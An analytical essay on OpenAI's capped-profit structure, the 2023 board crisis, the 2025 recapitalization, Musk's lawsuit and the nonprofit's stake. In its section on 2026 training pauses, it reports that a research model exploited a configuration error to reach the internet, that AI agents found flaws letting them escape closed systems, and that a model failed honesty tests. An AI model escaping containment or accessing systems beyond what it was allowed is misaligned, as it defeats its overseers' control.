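The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, during the Thrive sale. Within a day Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers draw up papers for a new company to take in OpenAI's staff, and he offered jobs to everyone who left. On November 20, The Decoder (2023) reported that about 650 of OpenAI's 770 employees were threatening to quit, a number that soon rose to 730. Altman returned five days after he was fired.

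Employees had a clear financial reason to want Altman back. The sale was due to end in early December, and Thrive had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without him. Thrive was pressing ahead, but it assumed he would return.

The threat to join Microsoft may have been partly a bluff. Current and former staff disliked Microsoft's bureaucracy and feared losing money if they moved there, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which relays reporting by Business Insider. An employee who left might have missed the sale. Signing the letter made financial sense if the threat worked and nobody had to carry it out.

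There were other reasons to sign. Sutskever had helped remove Altman and had written a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying", but he signed anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that he testified he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. That motive is hard to separate from money, since his own stake would have lost value if OpenAI had collapsed. But new employees earned no units until their first anniversary, so some of the 730 who signed probably had nothing to sell in December.

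Money probably mattered a great deal to many who signed, but the money at stake would have come from a sale at an $86 billion valuation. Most of them were still far from receiving payouts that would reach the caps, so doubling or halving the caps would have changed their reasons for signing very little.

The revolt also affected who could slow OpenAI down. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove Altman, testified that Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threats more credible and gave Altman more leverage, according to Luciano-Adams. The board had the legal power to overrule the chief executive, but it gave way within a week.

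### What Altman and Brockman stood to gain

Altman had more say over OpenAI's pace than any investor, and he stood to gain little of the capped profit. He has repeatedly said he has no direct stake in the company, but he confirmed in court that he held an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He also testified that he gave $3.75 million to the nonprofit when it started, and later gave employees equity interests worth a multiple of that.

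The size of Altman's indirect interest is not public, but the cap limits how much it could pay him. The Y Combinator fund invested $10 million, so with a 100x cap the whole fund could have received at most $1 billion. If Altman had been entitled to a hypothetical tenth of that, his maximum would have been $100 million. Fore puts his salary at $76,000. The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo challenged Altman for telling the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity, without mentioning the indirect interest.

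Altman could also gain from OpenAI's growth in ways the cap did not cover. Molo questioned him about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he held stakes, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). One was a proposal to buy a large amount of energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the proposal had worried her, Local News Matters reported. A bigger OpenAI needs more electricity, so an owner of Helion would benefit from OpenAI's expansion even if OpenAI never paid out any profit, and would benefit just as much if OpenAI grew quickly but came second to Google.

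The cap was more relevant to Brockman, the company's president. He testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had not invested his own money, according to Newsday (2026). At a valuation of $852 billion, his stake is about 3.5 percent of OpenAI. If the company's value rises by a tenth, he now gains about $3 billion.

The $30 billion is the value of his stake after the caps ended. His maximum payout under the old contract is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the cap reduced his gain from coming first. If the maximum was $5 billion, he might have reached it without OpenAI coming first, and would then have had no further financial reason to race. If it was $50 billion, the cap might never have affected him.

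Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Molo also confronted Brockman with a 2017 journal entry that read "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and asked why he had not donated most of his stake to the nonprofit. The entry shows that Brockman thought about becoming very rich two years before the cap existed, but not that money later determined how fast he wanted OpenAI to move. If his goal was a billion dollars, a cap of several billion would not have kept him from reaching it.

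Executives can also care about winning for its own sake. Altman told CNBC in June 2026 that there was "a race to deliver the best technology and build the best business". He talks like this and has almost no stake in the company, so a cap on other people's returns probably wouldn't make him slow down.

### The nonprofit's board and the residual

The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, and on paper the nonprofit stood to gain the most from winning because it would receive the residual. In the earlier example, where first place is worth $5 trillion and second place $200 billion, coming first would bring the nonprofit a residual of $4.725 trillion. A board that valued money as an owner does would have had nearly as much reason to race as shareholders without a cap.

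But a charity's directors might value the money differently. They can't keep it, and there may be a limit to how much their charity can spend well, which would work like a second cap. Suppose the directors saw good uses for only $500 billion. If moving faster raised the chance of coming first by five percentage points, it would be worth $25 billion to them, compared with $236 billion if they valued every dollar equally. If second place were worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $725 billion for it, which is already more than it could use well, so the directors would have no financial reason to prefer first place.

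A charity devoted to humanity should also count the harm an accident would do to people outside the company, and it can regard a careful rival's success as its own, so the Charter's pledge to stop competing with such a rival makes sense. But directors could also believe that their charity would use the profits better than Google's shareholders would, and then their public spirit would make them want OpenAI to win.

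OpenAI's directors in 2023 did not act like owners trying to maximize the residual. They removed a successful chief executive during an $86 billion share sale. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, told the court that their mandate was to oversee the for-profit company and that they could no longer trust the information they received.

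There is also little sign that anyone at the nonprofit was waiting for the money. Luciano-Adams reports that the nonprofit had no full-time employees until recently and had made few grants. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time staff there before March 2026. An organization with ambitious spending plans would probably have hired someone to work on them.

The charitable board could have made the cap effective, because profits above the caps would go to the charity rather than to investors, and the board may not have valued them much. But it needed practical control of the pace, and in November 2023 it had little when staff and Microsoft opposed it. The new board was also less focused on safety. Nadella acknowledged vetoing some proposed directors and approving others. He said he had suggested mostly general business leaders because he "didn’t think the challenge was safety".

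### Rivals

The cap did not change what Google, Anthropic and Musk's xAI stood to gain from reaching AGI first, because they had no such cap themselves and no claim on OpenAI's profits above the cap. If OpenAI had slowed down, that would mainly have improved their chances of getting there first.

Competitors could also recruit OpenAI's staff. During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff offered to match the pay of anyone who left the company, according to Fortune (2023). An engineer who disliked a capped stake could take an uncapped one elsewhere, which gave OpenAI another reason to compensate its employees for the cap.

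### OpenAI before and after October 2025

OpenAI showed no obvious slowdown while the cap existed. We would expect one if the cap had held the company back.

OpenAI moved fast under the cap. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Altman did not tell the board about the decision. According to The Next Web, McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed legal clearance to launch GPT-4 Turbo in India without a safety review. These incidents suggest that the cap did not make OpenAI's management patient, although they don't show what management would have done without the cap.

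Spending also surged before the caps ended. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Senator Warren's office. In September 2025 it agreed to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia, which promised to invest up to $100 billion in return. It also made a $300 billion agreement with Oracle before the recapitalization. By January 2026 OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year.

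After the caps ended, the spending plans continued to grow. PitchBook (2026) puts OpenAI's committed computing costs at $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028. These figures are far below the $175 billion average, so the two sources probably count different obligations. Both include commitments OpenAI made while the caps still existed, so later payments can't simply be attributed to the caps' removal.

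OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice in 2026, even though it had no profit cap. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reported on August 19 that the company had stopped for two weeks after finding safety risks in its next model, Astra. OpenAI suspended training again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

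During the second pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its closed research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training.

OpenAI also called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. At the time, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock-market listing until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports that Altman linked the postponement to safety concerns.

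Anthropic also slowed some of its work. In an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both companies had reported that test versions of their models accessed outside computer systems, and both had said it would make sense to pace development.

These pauses show that a company can slow down without a profit cap when its models cause alarming incidents. Uncapped shareholders also had a lot to lose from a serious accident or public scandal. But OpenAI's two training pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the company had a new model on the market within two months of shelving the old one. Nobody knows whether capped owners would have accepted a longer delay.

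### Why the comparison can't isolate the cap

Too much else changed between the capped and uncapped periods to isolate the cap's effect. By 2026 OpenAI's models were capable enough to break out of closed test systems, which gave it a reason to pause that it hadn't had in 2022. It also had more money, stronger competitors and a stock-market listing to prepare for. The recapitalization that removed the caps also changed Microsoft's rights and the form of everyone's stakes on the same day.

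The caps' effect on incentives also had no clear end date. Investors had been demanding a restructuring since October 2024, so people at OpenAI could expect uncapped shares a year before they received them. If that expectation made them hurry, the effect would appear in the period before the caps were formally removed, including in the deals with Nvidia and Oracle.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would remove some of these problems. If both companies sped up equally after October 2025, the cause was probably something they had in common, such as better models or more eager investors. If only OpenAI sped up, the end of the caps would be a more plausible explanation. But Anthropic could also speed up in response to OpenAI, and the comparison would then hide the effect of ending the caps.

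Comparing people inside OpenAI would be more informative. Two researchers doing the same job could have joined at different times and held units with different amounts of room below their caps. If the cap weakened the incentive to race, the researcher closer to the cap should have been more willing to delay a release. Testing this would require each employee's target redemption amount and a record of who argued for and against specific launches.

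Internal messages could also help. The trial revealed private journals, emails and board memos, so OpenAI and Microsoft clearly kept records of how their leaders thought about money. A message in which an executive accepted a delay because the extra profit would go to the nonprofit anyway would be direct evidence that the cap worked. The most useful messages would be from the weeks around May 2025, when OpenAI announced that it would give investors uncapped shares, because the company's technology could not have changed much in that time.

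OpenAI's stock-market filing may eventually show what its executives own. The company submitted the filing confidentially and must publish it at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors. The filing should clarify Brockman's current stake and any interest Altman has, but measuring how the cap affected their incentives would also require knowing each holder's old limit.

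## Why was the cap removed, and how?

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, at the end of a restructuring that took more than a year. The best-supported reason is that OpenAI wanted to raise far more money from investors who could buy uncapped shares in its rivals. The regulators who could have stopped the restructuring concentrated on who would control OpenAI and put no new limit on shareholders' returns.

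### From the 2024 plan to the closing

In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose and no limit on shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have given up control of the new company in exchange for a large block of its shares, Axios reported. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

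In April 2025, more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to intervene (Goldman, 2025). They mainly wanted to preserve the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* also quoted Altman's 2020 remark that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything humanity could ever reach. Altman had added that it was not okay for one group of investors to have that.

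SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI abandons plan to spin off for-profit arm* (2025) reports that Altman told employees in a memo on May 5, 2025, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to separate the company from the nonprofit. The nonprofit would keep control and become a large shareholder. But OpenAI would still remove the caps and give investors and employees ordinary shares. OpenAI (2025) said it decided to leave the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

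Microsoft had not yet agreed. On September 11, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding in a joint statement, without giving financial details. The same day, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, by OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), put the nonprofit's future stake at more than $100 billion. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to reject that plan, arguing that all of OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

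OpenAI formally notified California of the transaction on October 10 and 13. California's agreement with OpenAI is dated October 27. Delaware announced its decision on October 28, the same day OpenAI completed the recapitalization.

### Altman's reason for dropping the cap

In one sentence of his May letter, Altman wrote that OpenAI was ending the cap because the capped structure had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but didn't in a world of "many great AGI companies". He did not explain why the number of companies should matter. Competition might make a cap less necessary, less likely to be reached, or harder to maintain.

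The idea that competition makes a cap less necessary has some merit. Rival companies have to keep prices down, so customers receive more of the benefits of AGI, and no single group of investors can own all the profits. But the remaining profits still go to investors. The public gets a share only through taxes and lower prices, whereas the cap reserved everything above a certain level for a charity.

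If the cap was meant to weaken the incentive to race, competition makes it more necessary. A company far ahead of everyone else can spend a few extra months on safety testing and keep its lead, but one with close rivals may lose its lead by waiting, so the reward for coming first matters more to its decision. A cap on one company's investors would do little to slow its rivals, but that is a reason to extend the cap to other companies rather than abolish it.

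Whether competition makes a cap less likely to bind depends on how much total profit remains. Suppose a single dominant company would earn $5 trillion from AGI. If five companies split that sum equally, each would earn $1 trillion, more than the $275 billion needed to pay OpenAI's capped holders under the 2023 terms. Each share would fall below $275 billion only if there were at least 19 companies. But if competition also cut total profits to $1 trillion, five companies would earn $200 billion each, and OpenAI's nonprofit would get no residual.

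Investors seem to expect large profits despite the competition. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that in late 2026 OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, soon after Anthropic had listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. These valuations rest on forecasts and could prove far too high, but they suggest that two strong competitors could each earn more than OpenAI's old caps allowed its investors.

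Altman's reason is most convincing as a claim that the cap made it harder for OpenAI to compete for investors. An investor who dislikes a capped stake can buy an uncapped one from a competitor, and Altman noted in his letter that Anthropic and xAI were already public benefit corporations. But even if the cap put OpenAI at a disadvantage, the public may still have needed it.

### Money, a listing and Microsoft

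The best-supported reason for removing the cap is OpenAI's need for capital. Altman wrote in the May letter that supplying AI to everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. Taylor said in September that the recapitalization would let OpenAI raise the capital its mission required. By then OpenAI also had to pay for its $300 billion agreement with Oracle. Its lawyers made a similar argument to a jury in 2026, saying that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

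All of these statements come from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the change as unavoidable. The investors' contracts are stronger evidence because they made billions of dollars conditional on a restructuring, although they don't single out the cap. There is much less evidence that OpenAI needed to drop the cap to recruit staff. Altman promised all employees stock, but he didn't mention any difficulty in hiring in his letter, and OpenAI was already paying its staff extremely well.

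A future stock-market listing probably influenced the form of the restructuring. Shares of the same class on an exchange have to be interchangeable, and OpenAI stakes with different caps were not. Quartz described the September memorandum as a step that could let OpenAI restructure and eventually go public. By June 8, 2026, a little over seven months after the closing, OpenAI had submitted confidential listing papers (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

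A stock market listing better explains why OpenAI replaced its individually negotiated claims with interchangeable shares than why those shares had no cap. OpenAI could have made the shares interchangeable by giving each one the same maximum payout. Buyers might have disliked this, but it would have preserved some limit.

Microsoft could block the restructuring, which helps explain the terms. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations* reports that an investment in OpenAI depended on the two companies reaching a deal before the end of 2025, so each month of negotiation put more pressure on OpenAI than on Microsoft. But OpenAI had announced the end of the caps in May, while the negotiations were still going on. Unless Microsoft had demanded this privately, its power affected how much it received more than whether the caps would end.

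In Obsolete, Lovely offers a different explanation. He infers from the political capital OpenAI used to remove the caps that investors must have seen a real chance of reaching them. To show how much might be at stake, he uses assumptions by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, which put OpenAI's value after AGI at $30.9 trillion. With the caps in place, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of that.

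But investors could want the caps removed even if they didn't expect to reach them, as the option calculation showed. Even a 1 percent chance of $30.9 trillion has an expected value of $309 billion, more than all the capped claims of 2023.

Lovely may also overestimate the political damage from removing the caps. Most of the opposition concerned the nonprofit's control, and he himself complains that the media treated OpenAI's concession on control as a major victory for its opponents. This let OpenAI remove the caps while appearing to give in. But OpenAI conceded on nonprofit control rather than on the caps, which fits Lovely's view that the caps mattered.

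Musk attributed the cap's removal to personal enrichment. Many employees and executives held capped units and stood to gain from the change. That gave them a motive, but it doesn't show that the motive drove the decision, and Altman, who announced it, had only a small indirect stake.

### Who had to agree

OpenAI needed several parties to approve the deal, or at least not to fight it.

| Party | Power over the deal | What it obtained |
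|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Could block the restructuring | About 27 percent of the shares, a licence until 2032 and a $250 billion order for cloud services |
| Delaware's attorney general | Could go to court for the nonprofit's beneficiaries | Nonprofit control and safety conditions |
| California's attorney general | Could go to court to protect charitable assets in California | Similar conditions, regular meetings and a promise to keep headquarters in California |
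| Recent investors | Could withhold money or withdraw it | Ordinary shares without a cap |
| The nonprofit's board | Had to approve the transaction | Continued control and a 26 percent stake |

Microsoft also made concessions. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and that the deal lifted a restriction on OpenAI's fundraising that dated from their 2019 partnership. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods only until 2030 or until the expert panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

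Microsoft and the other investors gained from the cap's removal, so they had less reason to defend it. Only the nonprofit's board and the attorneys general had a duty to consider what the public would lose, and almost every member of that board was also a director of the new company.

### The attorneys general's conditions

Jennings said she aimed to put safety before shareholders' financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and make sure it was treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Her office hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal, and then listed eight commitments by OpenAI. None of them sets a price for the nonprofit's lost rights or limits shareholders' returns.

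The main conditions in Delaware concern decisions inside OpenAI:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the public benefit corporation's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
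- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. Within a year, the nonprofit needed at least two directors, including the chair, who did not sit on both boards.

The California Attorney General (2025) obtained similar promises in a signed memorandum. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to certain changes that would weaken its rights. California then has time to go to court, but it has no automatic veto.

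The California memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. The attorney general agreed not to object to the deal, relying on OpenAI's representation that it was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The memorandum does not state a price or mention the profit caps.

The rule about safety decisions addresses the incentive to race more directly than the cap did. The cap reduced what some holders could gain from winning but still let them consider money. Under the new rule, directors must ignore shareholders' gains, which are now unlimited, when they decide about safety. If they follow it, they could delay a dangerous launch even when shareholders stand to gain billions from it.

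However, the rule depends on the directors recognizing a decision as a safety matter. A plan to train models faster or double spending on computing could look like ordinary business, even though it increases the pressure on rivals. The rule also doesn't change what employees and executives gain from a quick launch, and the directors rely on them for much of their information.

Critics doubted that the directors would be independent enough to use their powers. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out to Obsolete that the two boards were identical except for Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. His claim is too strong for 2023, when the board fired Altman, but Altman's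 reinstatement supports his doubts about the board's practical power.

Both attorneys general said they would keep watching. In a November update, opponents at Not For Private Gain proposed five indicators for judging over the following year whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously. Enforcing the conditions requires officials willing to challenge a very powerful company. Lovely notes that OpenAI executives had privately suggested the company might leave California if it could not restructure. Altman publicly denied making that threat to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

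### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit was the remaining threat to the new structure. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict. The jury answered only questions about the time limit, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense.

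International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates. The caps were in force on all three dates and for at least three years afterward. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI was entitled to remove the caps, but it ended a lawsuit that might have reversed their removal.

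Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. It is unclear whether he had done so by December 2026. His company xAI did file an appeal there, but in a separate case about data-centre trade secrets. Two legal scholars writing in Down To Earth expected any appeal in the main case to focus on when Musk should have known that OpenAI had changed. Even if he won, the result might only be that a court would then consider his accusations.

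The scholars also concluded that private individuals are poorly placed to enforce a nonprofit's rules. Musk was a competitor as well as a former donor, and his money and motives became part of the case. The attorneys general have clearer authority to act for the public, but they had already agreed not to oppose the deal.

### Why the $38 billion ceiling is different

On April 27, 2026, shortly before the verdict, Microsoft (2026) announced the agreement that made its licence non-exclusive. OpenAI's products will normally still appear first on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue, but OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft, up to the new ceiling, regardless of technological progress.

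*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts these payments at 20 percent of revenue. The companies did not announce the ceiling. The Information reported that it was $38 billion, but Reuters could not immediately verify that figure, according to Mint.

The new limit sounds like the old profit cap, but it applies to a different kind of payment.

| | Microsoft's old profit cap | The 2026 ceiling |
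|---|---|---|
| Payment it limits | Profits from Microsoft's ownership stake | A share of OpenAI's revenue |
| Amount | $92 billion, before yearly increases | Reportedly $38 billion |
| When Microsoft reaches it | After about $179 billion of total profits | After about $190 billion of revenue |
| Who benefits from money above it | Other capped holders, then the nonprofit | All of OpenAI's shareholders, including Microsoft |

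OpenAI can reach the new ceiling on its payments to Microsoft without making a profit or building AGI. Exame reports that OpenAI told investors it expected revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. Microsoft would receive $28 billion of that. If the ceiling counts payments from the start of 2026, OpenAI would owe the remaining $10 billion after another $50 billion of revenue, probably in 2028. Slower sales would delay that date.

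Every dollar that OpenAI no longer pays Microsoft stays in the company. With the October 2025 stakes, about 27 cents of it would belong to Microsoft as a shareholder, 26 cents to the nonprofit and 47 cents to everyone else. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received the whole dollar once the caps had been reached. The new ceiling on these payments also makes rapid growth more valuable to OpenAI's owners, because OpenAI stops paying Microsoft a fifth of its revenue once it reaches the limit. If the ceiling affects the incentive to race at all, it strengthens that incentive slightly.

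### Raising money without a cap

A limit on payments to Microsoft makes OpenAI's shares easier to sell to public investors, who can now estimate the cost of those payments. But OpenAI had not gone public by early December 2026. Brockman said in November that he thought the company would be ready in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the IPO is targeted for the first half of that year.

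OpenAI was also having trouble raising private money. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, and by December 1 it had cut its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had not completed the round. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that annualized revenue in November was nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter.

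Removing the cap may still have helped OpenAI raise money. The company had raised $122 billion earlier in 2026, and it might have had to offer worse terms with a cap. But these difficulties make it harder to blame the old structure for investors' reluctance in general, because by late 2026 investors could buy OpenAI shares with unlimited returns, and many still hesitated over the price and the company's losses.

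## What did the nonprofit give up, and what did it get?

The nonprofit accepted less money if OpenAI is extremely successful in exchange for more if it is only moderately successful. Under the 2023 terms, it would have received about 2 percent of the first $275 billion OpenAI paid out and 100 percent of anything beyond that. Since October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has held about 26 percent of the company's shares and a warrant that will give it more shares if the price rises more than tenfold. The Foundation gains from the exchange if OpenAI pays its owners less than about $363 billion over its lifetime. Above that amount, it loses more with every additional dollar OpenAI pays out.

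### The old claim and the new one

The table is an illustration that uses the 2023 caps before any yearly increases. It leaves out the warrant and assumes the Foundation keeps exactly 26 percent.

| Total paid out | Old claim | 26 percent stake | Effect of the exchange on the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2.2 billion | $26 billion | Gains $23.8 billion |
| $275 billion | $6.1 billion | $71.5 billion | Gains $65.4 billion |
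| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion | None |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $130 billion | Loses $101 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion | Loses $471 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion | Loses $3.43 trillion |

Once total payouts passed $275 billion, the old claim gave the nonprofit everything except the $268.9 billion owed to the other holders. That claim and a 26 percent share are worth the same when total payouts reach $268.9 billion ÷ 0.74, or about $363 billion. The Foundation can gain at most $65 billion from the exchange, while its loss grows without limit as payouts rise above $363 billion.

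The escalator would have raised the break-even point. If it had doubled every capped claim, the nonprofit's old and new claims would have been worth the same at total payouts of about $727 billion. At $500 billion, the old terms would have given the nonprofit only $11 billion, making the 26 percent stake a much better deal.

The break-even point also depends on the order of payment. In Levine's account of the contracts, the residual begins as soon as Microsoft reaches its cap, which would lower the break-even point to about $237 billion. Investors who joined in early 2026 bought about 14 percent of OpenAI. If they took 14 percent of every payout under either structure, the break-even point would rise to $423 billion, and the Foundation's loss at $1 trillion would shrink from $471 billion to about $367 billion.

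The table also doesn't account for how long the nonprofit would have waited. Suppose OpenAI pays out $1 trillion in equal amounts over 20 years. The nonprofit would start receiving the residual only in the sixth year, while a shareholder would receive money from the first. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the old claim is worth $227 billion today and the new one $111 billion. The old claim is still worth about twice as much as the new one, compared with nearly three times as much without discounting.

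Finally, a valuation of $500 billion is what investors think OpenAI's future payouts are worth today, after allowing for the wait and the chance of failure. If OpenAI succeeds, it will have to pay out far more than $500 billion to justify that price.

### What investors and employees gained

Above the old caps, investors and employees received nothing from each further dollar. They now receive about 74 cents, including Microsoft's 27. According to an article in the National Law Review, current and former employees hold about 26 percent, which leaves about 21 cents for other investors.

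After the exchange, most of the extra money from coming first would go to the formerly capped holders, who can keep it, instead of to a charity. This greatly increased their financial reason to want OpenAI to win. In the earlier example, where first place is worth $5 trillion and second place $500 billion, they gained nothing from winning under the cap. With 74 percent of the shares, they would gain $3.33 trillion, and the nonprofit's gain would fall from $4.5 trillion to $1.17 trillion.

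The exchange gave the nonprofit a stronger financial reason to value moderate success, which is a real improvement, but it made the capped holders less cautious. In the earlier choice between a careful plan worth $200 billion and a reckless one that earns $5 trillion or nothing, capped holders needed a 73 percent chance of success to prefer the reckless plan. The nonprofit would have received $4.4 billion from the careful plan, so a board that cared only about its average income would have accepted a 0.1 percent chance. As ordinary shareholders, both groups would now accept a 4 percent chance.

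### The warrant

The warrant restores a little of what the nonprofit lost in the most extreme outcomes. According to OpenAI, it expires after 15 years, and the number of extra shares depends on how far the share price then exceeds a set level. For the share price to rise tenfold in that time, it would have to grow about 17 percent a year. Because OpenAI keeps issuing new shares, its total value would have to rise even more, from $500 billion in October 2025 to above $5 trillion, whereas the old residual began at $275 billion.

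OpenAI has not published the formula. Obsolete cites a report by The Information that at a valuation of $5 trillion the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description unless the contract awards a large block at once, because a price barely above the threshold should otherwise bring few extra shares. Even an extra $500 billion would bring the Foundation's total to only $1.8 trillion, compared with $4.73 trillion under the old terms if OpenAI paid out its full value.

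OpenAI says the stake and the warrant position the Foundation to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Without the warrant, the Foundation's stake is slightly smaller than Microsoft's 27 percent, so the claim depends on a very large rise in the share price or on Microsoft selling some shares.

### How much did the nonprofit lose?

Mowshowitz puts the loss at more than $250 billion and sees a plausible case for more than $500 billion, though he leaves the full calculation to others. The Midas Project, a watchdog group he quotes, describes the loss as "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars" that humanity was already entitled to. The group suggests that OpenAI's nonprofit may have handed more of the public's wealth to private interests than any other charity ever has.

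"Already entitled" is too strong, because the nonprofit had a right to the residual only if there was one. Under the caps in the table, total payouts would have to reach about $700 billion for the nonprofit to lose $250 billion, and about $1.04 trillion for it to lose $500 billion. If all the caps had doubled, the same losses would require total payouts of about $1.06 trillion and $1.4 trillion.

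Lovely's argument in Obsolete relies on much larger numbers. He reports that Korinek estimates AGI's worldwide value at between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion, and the world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year. Lovely bases his $30.9 trillion valuation of OpenAI on Korinek's assumptions about the company's share of that value. If OpenAI paid out that much, the nonprofit would have received $30.6 trillion under the old terms and would receive about $8 trillion under the new ones.

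These estimates are the weakest part of the critics' case. The top of Korinek's range is 57 times the bottom, and nobody knows how much of AGI's value its developer could keep after competition and taxes. Mowshowitz himself calls the $30.9 trillion calculation "deeply silly", partly because each additional dollar of profit is worth less as profits grow.

But the critics' argument doesn't depend on such numbers. If OpenAI will pay out either $100 billion or $5 trillion, the old claim is worth more on average as long as the chance of the higher figure is above 0.7 percent. If the higher figure is only $1 trillion, the chance has to exceed about 5 percent. Many of OpenAI's investors presumably believe the chance is higher than that.

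For a fuller comparison, the next table applies the option formula used to price the cap to the nonprofit's whole old claim as of October 2025. It assumes that OpenAI was worth $500 billion under either structure, that it pays everything out after ten years, and that the interest rate is 4 percent.

| Volatility of OpenAI's value | Old claim with fixed caps | Old claim if all caps grow by 20 percent a year |
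|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | $340 billion | $81 billion |
| 60 percent | $405 billion | $259 billion |

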